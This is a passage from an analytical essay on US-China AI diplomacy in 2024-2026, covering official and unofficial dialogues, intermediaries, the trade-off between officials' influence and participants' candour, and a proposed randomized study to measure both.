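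Unofficial participants could have contributed expertise. They could not have helped as much with the agenda, because only the governments could decide whether to include chip controls. But an American who had spent years in these dialogues could at least have warned that the Chinese would raise chip controls.

The official channel ended with the change of administration in Washington. It produced little apart from the leaders' November 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes someone who urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue and found the team not particularly interested.

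### The official talks of 2026

The release of Mythos changed that. Officials said there were quiet discussions before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 about reviving talks on an emergency channel. On 19 May China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

The White House made no formal announcement at the time. Trump told Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails while competing, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. Experts who wanted to help prepare the talks had a Chinese announcement and two American television interviews to work from. They also knew that the leaders would meet again in September. Hass pointed out that the leaders knew this when they raised expectations in May, and so would want some progress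 to show.

Officials said little more over the summer. In July neither the White House nor the Treasury responded to the Washington Examiner's questions for *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, expected the first meeting to settle a few basic terms, such as what counts as a "frontier" AI model. Brookings and Tsinghua had already published three reports on terminology, so negotiators could have started from those.

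Outsiders were more directly involved by the end of August. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who attended the Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing, wrote on social media that the two sides had discussed AI guardrails there. The dialogue took place less than a month before the official talks, and Chinese officials attended. At about the same time, a source told Reuters that Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, had become an important go-between and was sounding out Chinese counterparts on American proposals. Mundie co-chairs an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI.

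Chen does not specify which proposals Mundie raised. Washington had floated a proposal to ask AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. A former executive is well placed to ask Chinese experts whether their companies would agree to this, and a lukewarm answer would embarrass nobody. But if officials gave Mundie the proposals and wanted to hear the replies, his role was close to that of a back channel, even if he had no power to accept anything.

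Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September for trade consultations that also covered AI. Bessent called the meeting "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). China's commerce ministry described it as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

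The people who negotiate tariffs were therefore now leading the official talks, which the White House, the State Department and China's foreign ministry had run in 2024. Asia Society points out that the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI and that Bessent's small staff would be stretched. This may help explain why a go-between was useful.

Later that week, at the end of Xi's state visit, the two governments announced the dialogue in slightly different words, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would happen "by" November. The Chinese text called it the "AI Dialogue" and said "in" November. The White House said the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese announcement did not use it.

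They also agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it or what each side would tell the other. The experts at the invented Geneva meeting were working on these questions, and experts at real meetings could do the same.

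In a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The National Committee's dialogue had already recommended making the two countries' testing methods compatible. The dialogue may not have influenced him, since testing is an obvious subject for AI talks and Treasury staff could have thought of it themselves.

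Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should keep AI under human control, but there is no mention of military decisions or of an agreement about them. An American at the next unofficial meeting could usefully ask Chinese colleagues whether people in Beijing think the leaders agreed to anything.

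It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November round. On 24 November the Chinese business outlet Caixin still described the round as due that month, and neither government seems to have announced that it took place. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What unofficial talks are for once official ones exist

Unofficial talks can prepare for official ones, run in parallel with them or get in their way. Their role depends largely on the purpose of the official talks. MacCarthy and Schonander want the two sides to regularly exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, without trading concessions. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would place some limits on AI development in both countries, and probably tighter ones on China's. An exchange of methods would be much like a Track II seminar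 attended by officials, and would take over some of the work that unofficial dialogues do now. Negotiating limits would leave unofficial dialogues with more to do, because someone would have to find out which limits the two sides were willing to discuss.

The strongest argument for preparation is that governments lack people who know both the technology and the other side. Asia Society calls part of this problem the "expertise-authority gap", in which officials who understand advanced models rarely have the power to make decisions about them, and officials with that power can't evaluate a model.

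Much of the US government's expertise in testing AI models is in the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its nearest Chinese counterpart, CnAISDA, is a network that does not test models itself, although some of its members do. At an unofficial meeting, a CAISI adviser can talk with a scientist from one of those members without anyone having to decide whether their organizations are of equal rank. Asia Society finds that American officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with Chinese AI safety experts, so participants in unofficial talks may know people in Beijing whom those officials need to meet.

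The Chinese government already relies heavily on outside experts. Its foreign ministry consults think tanks such as Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, whose dean, Xue Lan, also chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. Proposals for formal ways to consult experts are therefore aimed mostly at the US government.

Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, suggests that the US government ask for public comments on what the AI dialogue should cover, as it did on tariffs after the May summit. It could ask which safety efforts would work less well without the other government, what early signs of danger people see in the latest openly available models, and which company practices both governments might endorse. This would cost little and would let people without contacts at the Treasury contribute. But companies will not describe their worst incidents in a public document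 that competitors and Chinese officials can read, so public comments are better for choosing topics than for gathering confidential information. Some companies will also use the process to lobby.

Kimmel also asked 13 people to rate 12 possible topics for their value and for the chance that official talks would make progress on them. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in US-China talks, and six worked on AI safety or in Track II. Both groups thought the topics valuable. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The AI safety group was more hopeful about nearly every topic.

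The sample is tiny and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but the pattern is plausible because the first group has seen talks collapse over a balloon or a visit to Taiwan, while the second focuses on the risks. A Track II delegation of only AI specialists may therefore give a government ideas that are technically sound but diplomatically unworkable. It should probably include someone who has negotiated with China and seen talks fail.

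There is less agreement about whether outsiders should attend the official talks. MacCarthy and Schonander would pair senior officials with technical experts from government agencies. Triolo would also include people with "lab-level expertise". A company engineer could answer questions that no official can, but would face a government whose own companies want to catch up. As part of a government delegation, the engineer could also no longer claim to speak as a private person. Keeping experts on call in the next room would provide most of the benefit.

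Finally, Kimmel suggests that governments get "closer to the margins" of the Track II dialogues. Officials could do this by sending questions beforehand and meeting participants afterwards, without joining the discussion. Concordia AI counts 12 such dialogues between China and the West.

Holding unofficial talks alongside official ones makes most sense for subjects that the official talks leave out. MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude export controls and Chinese access to American models from the official dialogue, because either subject could cause it to fail. Experts can still discuss these subjects unofficially and find out, for example, whether Chinese hospitals could benefit from security fixes found using a restricted American model. Unofficial talks can also continue when official ones stop. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has continued since 2019, while the official channel opened,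 lapsed and reopened under different ministries.

Unofficial talks interfere with official ones when governments can no longer tell which message reflects the other side's position. In 1993 Israel and the Palestinians were holding official talks in Washington and secret talks in Norway, and most of the negotiators in Washington did not know about the secret ones. They had spent months on positions that their own leaders were bypassing. Few people complained for long because the secret talks succeeded, but if those talks had failed, each side would have wondered which of the other's two positions was real.

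AI talks could face the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a go-between tells Chinese experts that Washington would accept voluntary reporting by companies, and a week later Bessent asks for something stricter. Beijing may conclude that the Americans are divided or that one of them is bluffing. The Treasury can prevent this by telling its Chinese counterparts directly whether the go-between is carrying its proposals.

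A go-between who is carrying government proposals should also tell the other members of their own dialogue, and hand the chair to a colleague until that work is over. Otherwise, those members may believe they are in an independent discussion while the Chinese delegation treats everything their co-chair says as American policy.

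## What closeness to government does to candour and influence

A convener who replaces a professor with a retired deputy minister will probably find it easier to get a hearing at the ministry, but may also get a more cautious discussion. In this trade-off, known as the autonomy dilemma, participants close to government have more influence with officials but think less freely than independent participants. Researchers have studied one of these two predictions much more than the other, though practitioners often treat the dilemma as settled.

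### Two versions of the dilemma

The Philippine scholar Herman Kraft (2000) described this problem in *The Autonomy Dilemma of Track 2 Diplomacy in Southeast Asia*, using the example of ASEAN-ISIS, a network of research institutes in the countries of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). From 1993 its members met ASEAN's foreign ministers every year, and their advice helped create the region's official security forum. Kraft argued that such links gave the institutes privileged information and a chance to influence policy, but weakened their critical thinking. Some of the newer member institutes were government agencies.

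In 1997 Hun Sen led a coup in Cambodia just before the country was due to join ASEAN. Some ASEAN-ISIS members drafted a statement criticising it. Others objected that the statement would violate ASEAN's principle of non-interference, and the network never issued it. The draft still reached some foreign ministers, perhaps through the same government connections that had kept the network from publishing it.

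The Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP) gave up more candour. Its founders had hoped it would be a safe place to discuss Taiwan with China, but China joined on condition that the subject never came up. In 2009 its Chinese members were still insisting on a pre-approved list of Taiwanese scholars who could attend. In return, CSCAP kept China's participation and gained some influence. Kraft notes in a postscript that official working groups gave its reports a prominent place. *Evaluating Track II Approaches to Security Diplomacy in the Asia Pacific* (Simon, 2001) also found some support for the idea that CSCAP had influenced the official forum.

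These cases show governments restricting what a group can publish or put on its agenda, but not that anyone in a closed meeting held back because an official was listening.

Jones writes in Canadian Government Executive that conveners face a dilemma over whom to invite. Influential participants can get their ideas to officials more easily, but may produce little original thinking. A more independent group has trouble getting its ideas to officials, who do not know or trust it. Jones sees no easy solution, and advises conveners to keep working to stop the talks from turning into an exchange of official positions.

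A convener can partly address Jones's problem by changing the guest list. Kraft's problem is harder to fix, because changing who attends doesn't make an institute less dependent on a government for money, access or permission. US-China AI dialogues can have both problems, since retired American officials bring their contacts and Chinese universities need approval to host.

### Separating the two claims

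The dilemma becomes testable if it is split into two claims:

- The presence of officials makes participants less candid.
- Ties to officials make transfer more likely, meaning that ideas from the talks move into policy or official negotiations.

A dialogue's ties to government can vary separately from whether officials attend. The participants might include a retired general who has ties but is no longer an official, or a junior embassy note-taker who is an official but may have no influence. This makes it hard to tell whether ties or attendance made the difference in a study that compares "close" dialogues with "independent" ones.

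Transfer also happens in two stages, first when officials hear an idea and then when a government acts on it. A participant who briefs an old colleague has completed the first stage, which is much easier than the second.

### Do ties to officials increase transfer?

There is some reason to expect that participants close to government pass on ideas more easily, because officials tend to distrust outsiders. Cynthia Chataway studied US officials' attitudes to Track II, or unofficial, talks in the late 1990s. Jones reports in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* that these attitudes had changed little since Joseph Montville's early work almost twenty years before, when many diplomats considered such talks irrelevant or a nuisance. Jones does not give Chataway's sample or figures. Officials like these should be more receptive to someone they know, but an official can dislike Track II and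 still borrow an idea from it, so a study of attitudes cannot show how often ideas from the talks reach government.

The broadest study of what organizers actually do is by Çuhadar and Dayton (2012), in *Oslo and Its Aftermath*. With two colleagues, they listed 79 unofficial Israeli-Palestinian initiatives that took place between 1992 and 2004. They interviewed 19 people involved in such work and held workshops in Istanbul and Washington with ten practitioners each. (The abstract says that 40 people attended the workshops, but the results count 39 people in all, which fits 19 interviews and 20 workshop participants.)

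The organizers preferred to influence policy by choosing the "right" participants, usually a mix of experts and politically influential people. Most organizers had only a vague idea of how participants would bring about change afterwards, and showed little interest in how officials made decisions. They also disagreed about who the right people were: one wanted only senior figures, another wanted technical experts with political connections, and a third wanted journalists. Çuhadar and Dayton concluded that nobody had yet confirmed the field's beliefs about transfer.

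Their figures also show why it is hard to do so. Of the 51 initiatives with elite or professional participants, 38 aimed at a specific product, such as proposals for negotiators, compared with only one of the 28 grassroots initiatives. The number of projects with such aims peaked at 28 during official negotiations and fell to nine after the second Palestinian uprising began in 2000. Well-connected people therefore tended to join projects designed to influence negotiations, and to do so while negotiations were under way. If their projects had more effect, the reason could be the connections, the design or the timing.

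Çuhadar (2009), in *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy*, examined four Israeli-Palestinian initiatives on water and Jerusalem. The initiatives affected how the official negotiations proceeded more than what the negotiators agreed. She found only one successful transfer to the outcome, in a case where the organizers had passed on their ideas effectively, the negotiators were open to outside information, and political leaders were willing to act. Transfer suffered when people or ideas from the talks reached one side's negotiators but not the other's.

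All four initiatives relied mainly on influential participants, and their connections were not enough. The comparison cannot show how a group without connections would have done.

Of the methods Çuhadar and Dayton identified, direct contact with official negotiators and mediators seemed to work best, along with placing participants in the official talks, often as advisers. One Israeli organization that had run a dialogue on Jerusalem passed its ideas to the American mediators before and during the Camp David negotiations, and the mediators tried some of them in the talks. US-China AI talks have no official mediator, so their participants cannot use this route and have to persuade the two governments separately.

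*Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Çuhadar, 2023), a later evidence review for the US Institute of Peace, covers research on dialogue between groups in long and bitter conflicts. Scholars had argued that participants closer to decision makers would have more influence. The review found that a growing number of studies suggest the relationship is less straightforward, because other conditions, such as timing, also matter. It cites David Capie's work on Southeast Asia, which suggests that ideas transfer most easily when decision makers are looking for new ones.

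Most of the review's evidence on transfer comes from single case studies, and wars between communities are quite different from a technological rivalry. Çuhadar co-wrote both the review and the 2012 study, so the three publications should not count as three independent confirmations.

Paffenholz and Hashem (2022) reached a similar conclusion about Yemen and Syria in *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking*, drawing on 31 interviewees and 25 workshop participants who had taken part in, organized or funded talks. They found that transfer from unofficial to official talks had mostly failed, mainly because the official talks had stalled. Some people described successes, but they gave few details and were often somewhat cynical about their effect. The US-Iran dialogue had the same difficulty.

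### Do officials make people less candid?

Researchers have written much less about this. The closest study is Berezhnova's (2022) master's thesis at Simon Fraser University in Canada, *The point is to not be diplomatic*. To learn what people in Asia-Pacific Track II networks do, she interviewed 18 members by video, some of them recruited through other participants' recommendations. She found that they mix diplomatic habits with distinctly undiplomatic ones and handle the tension between them expertly.

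Berezhnova explains this behaviour by the setting, the participants' backgrounds and how they act in the meeting. Her framework suggests that candour depends on more than whether officials are present. A retired ambassador may stay guarded without them, and a scientist may be blunt in front of them. But her thesis was exploratory and was not designed to compare sessions with and without officials. Interviewees who recommend each other may also well have similar opinions.

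Speaking to NPR, Samm Sacks praised the candour of unofficial AI talks and mentioned the lack of pressure to reach a public consensus. That pressure does not depend on whether officials attend. Private experts who must sign a joint statement could be less candid than a group that includes officials but doesn't have to issue one.

Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who takes part in talks on military AI, told NPR that Chinese participants had started to admit that China was behind in some areas. An admission of weakness is better evidence of candour than friendliness, though it might also help China argue against American chip controls.

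A less welcome example of candour comes from the same series of military AI talks, as a former senior US official recounted in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). During a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese official proposed a safety level of 75%. When the Americans objected to a 25% risk of an accident, he or she asked what the result would be: "One dead American?" The former US official thought this might have been a joke, but it was hardly an official talking point. If the word "official" is accurate, the person who spoke most freely at this supposedly Track II meeting was a government official.

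The same American assumed that someone at every meeting was assigned to collect information about the US side, and did not mind, because the Americans wanted their message to reach Beijing. This matters for the first claim, because participants who already assume that a government is listening may not behave very differently when an official openly joins them.

### Fifteen years of nuclear talks with officials

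The US-China nuclear dialogue of 2004 to 2019 helps show how officials affect candour, because their number changed while many of the participants stayed the same. Wheeler writes that only a few officials attended at first, but that their number grew until "Track 1.5" became a better description than "Track II". Over the same period, the Chinese participants went from reading out talking points to arguing with each other in front of the Americans, which suggests that the officials did not reduce candour by much.

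Officers from China's nuclear missile force followed a similar path. According to Santoro and Gromoll, none came to the first few meetings. From the late 2000s some sat against the back wall and rarely spoke. Later they moved to the conference table, and some presented papers that gave the Americans valuable insights into the force's strategy and operations. Retired officers were the first to present such papers, and serving officers followed.

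This doesn't prove that officials made the talks more candid, because the participants were also getting to know each other. They needed four or five years just to agree on basic concepts. The Chinese associated "deterrence" with blackmail, for instance, and looked alarmed when an American spoke of strengthening it. Growing trust could have outweighed any chilling effect the officials had. The format mattered too, since the Chinese spoke more freely in small groups and role-playing exercises. Familiarity did not help much when they discussed Taiwan. Each side would state its position and move on.

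American officials learned several things from these meetings:

- They heard early about Chinese objections to US missile defences in Japan and South Korea.
- From the early 2010s they noticed growing Chinese confidence that enough of China's nuclear weapons would survive an attack to strike back.
- They learned why Beijing refused official nuclear talks. It expected pressure to reveal details of its forces, and did not want nuclear weapons to dominate the relationship as they had between Washington and Moscow.

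The Americans gave more information than they received, though most of it was already public. Santoro and Gromoll think what Washington got in return was rarer and more significant, and call the dialogue a "win-win". Santoro helped organize the talks, and the Pentagon agency that paid for them also sponsored his and Gromoll's review. Wheeler is less enthusiastic. The Chinese avoided anything operational, and American participants complained that few people followed up on earlier discussions or turned even modest ideas into government action.

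The talks also failed at their main purpose, which was to prepare for official ones. They had excellent access to the US government, and many of its officials became regular participants. After a friendly summit between Obama and Xi in 2013, the organizers were ready to draft an agenda for official talks, but Beijing still refused.

Close ties may even have made official talks less likely. In 2010 Washington decided to brief China in detail on its new nuclear policy only through official channels, partly to encourage Beijing to open them. China declined, and Santoro and Gromoll think it was confident of getting the information elsewhere. Chinese participants later argued that official talks were unnecessary because the Track 1.5 dialogue was working so well. Beijing could hear from American officials there without negotiating with them. The argument may have been an excuse, since Beijing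 had other objections, but the Americans took it seriously enough to threaten to end the dialogue. Santoro has since written in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* that such talks should be neither "sideshows to, nor substitutes for" official ones.

### Did unofficial talks put AI on the 2023 summit agenda?

An unnamed American participant in the military AI talks, a former official, told DefenseScoop in May 2024 with "some degree of confidence" that AI probably would not have been among the seven results of the November 2023 summit without Track II. The participant argued that the subject was so complicated that officials on both sides had to become comfortable with it before they could recommend it to their leaders.

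AI had entered that series of talks around 2018, so there was time for this to happen. Word of the talks could also reach Washington. Former officials would tell old colleagues about them over a beer, and the American team met Pentagon officials responsible for policy and emerging technology before the May 2024 round. The participant could only "hope the same thing happens on the Chinese side", so the explanation lacks evidence from that side.

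AI could easily have reached the agenda for Biden and Xi's meeting even if American and Chinese experts had never spoken. ChatGPT had made AI a major political subject a year earlier. The UN Security Council discussed it in July 2023, and Britain held its AI summit two weeks before the two leaders met. Their staff would have had good reason to suggest the topic themselves. Agreeing to hold talks also required very little of either leader.

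The first official talks, in May 2024, are some evidence against the claim that years of unofficial dialogue had prepared officials well. If it had, the two sides would probably not have arrived with such different expectations. The experts may have made officials more willing to discuss AI without preparing them to do so.

### Did they produce the 2024 nuclear agreement?

In November 2024, the leaders agreed that humans, and not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan makes a stronger claim, telling NPR that this agreement was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level". He was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and joined the military AI talks around 2020, so he knows the subject and many of the people involved.

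The timing fits, since Brookings and Tsinghua published the same principle as a shared understanding in early 2024, months before the leaders endorsed it. Beijing had been reluctant to discuss nuclear weapons officially, so its agreement needs explaining. If Chinese experts had already accepted the idea in talks with Americans, they could have assured their government that it was not a trap.

But the United States needed no persuading, because the Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 review of nuclear policy to keep a human involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. China may not have needed much either, since few leaders would want to hand a nuclear launch decision to a machine, and the statement included no inspections or limits on weapons. Officials had begun their own talks on AI in May, so they could have proposed the statement directly. Track II may well have helped, but the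 public evidence does not show that the statement was "only possible" because of it.

The leaders agreed on a general principle about nuclear weapons but left out the more detailed work of Shanahan's group, which covered common definitions, a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, and standards for testing military AI. The group's members had used role-playing exercises, including one in which an AI-guided weapon kills a foreign pilot by mistake, to show that general principles would not be enough in a crisis. The same group with the same contacts produced both kinds of idea, so contacts alone cannot explain why one succeeded. The nuclear principle was short and required little of the governments, at least one of which already accepted it.

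The older nuclear dialogue included more officials and lasted 15 years, but could not get Beijing to open official talks. Here too, governments' willingness to act seems to explain the outcome better than participants' ties to government do. This fits Scott Kennedy's view that Track II needs government support on both sides. He also told NPR that it can buy time and prepare for new contacts, but cannot make up for a lack of leadership.

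### Participants grading their own work

Nearly all the evidence for these claims about the AI talks comes from people who took part. They know more than outsiders, but they have the usual reasons to exaggerate the value of their meetings, and might sincerely claim influence even if the talks had made no difference.

Participants also see only part of what happened. They remember years of meetings and then read about an agreement, but may know nothing of the official memos and phone calls in between. Journalists unintentionally make the problem worse because they look for participants after a success and rarely contact the organizers of a dialogue whose ideas went nowhere.

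Officials who drafted the 2023 agenda and the 2024 statement could settle much of this, especially those with no connection to Track II. Chinese officials' answers would be the most valuable and the hardest to get. Before mentioning any dialogue, a researcher should ask each official when and from whom they first heard the idea.

### Which claim has better support?

The claim about transfer has better evidence, if it means only that ties to government help ideas reach officials. The American mediators at Camp David heard ideas from the Jerusalem dialogue because its organizers contacted them, and CSCAP's reports reached official working groups. The evidence that ties make governments act on what they hear is much weaker.

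The claim that closeness to government reduces candour is plausible but largely untested. A scholar whose promotion depends on a ministry will probably say less in front of its officials. The nuclear talks became more open while more officials attended, but it is unclear whether they would have been even more open without those officials.

### A study that could separate them

A hypothetical AI dialogue has 20 participants and meets twice a year. Each meeting has two half-day sessions with the same chair, equally sensitive subjects and no public statement. A coin toss decides which session one official from each government will attend, and everyone knows the result beforehand. A separate toss for each session decides who reports its ideas to the two governments.

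| | No officials attend | Officials attend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The convener's staff send a written report | Neither presence nor ties | Presence without the added help of ties |
| Participants with good contacts deliver the same report in person | Ties without presence | Both |

Comparing the columns shows how the presence of officials affects candour, and comparing the rows shows how ties to government affect the transfer of ideas. The two effects can't be fully separated, because officials who attend will take some ideas back to their governments themselves.

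To measure candour, the convener could ask after each session, "Did you decide not to say something relevant?" A Chinese participant might be afraid to answer yes, so each person first tosses a coin in private. Anyone who gets heads ticks "yes" regardless of the truth, and anyone who gets tails answers honestly. A "yes" then incriminates nobody, but the convener can still estimate how many people held back. If s is the share of cards marked "yes" and q is the share of people who held back, then

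$$s = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = 2s - 1$$

If 14 of 20 cards say "yes", s is 70% and the estimate for q is 40%.

This protection makes the results less precise. If 40% of people held back without officials present and 60% did so with them, a session without officials would produce an average of 14 "yes" cards and a session with them 16, a gap that could easily be chance. Three dialogues running the study for three years would collect 360 cards for each kind of session, with about 252 and 288 marked "yes". If officials made no difference, a gap that large would appear less than once in 400 tries. The evidence would be somewhat weaker than this suggests, because the same people would be answering repeatedly.

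To measure transfer, a researcher could show a list of ideas, a year later, to officials who had attended none of the sessions and ask which ones they had come across and where. Half the ideas would come from the dialogue, and half would be equally plausible ones that nobody there had discussed. If officials recognized 30% of the dialogue's ideas and 28% of the others, the talks would have added very little. This comparison addresses the main weakness of the claims about 2023 and 2024, that the ideas might have reached officials without the talks.

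The study would provide little evidence on whether governments act on ideas, since that happens too rarely to count over three years. Governments might also refuse to schedule their officials' attendance by coin toss. A convener who already invites officials to a closing session could start by handing out the cards before and after they arrive. But the officials would always come last, so a drop in candour might only mean that people were tired.
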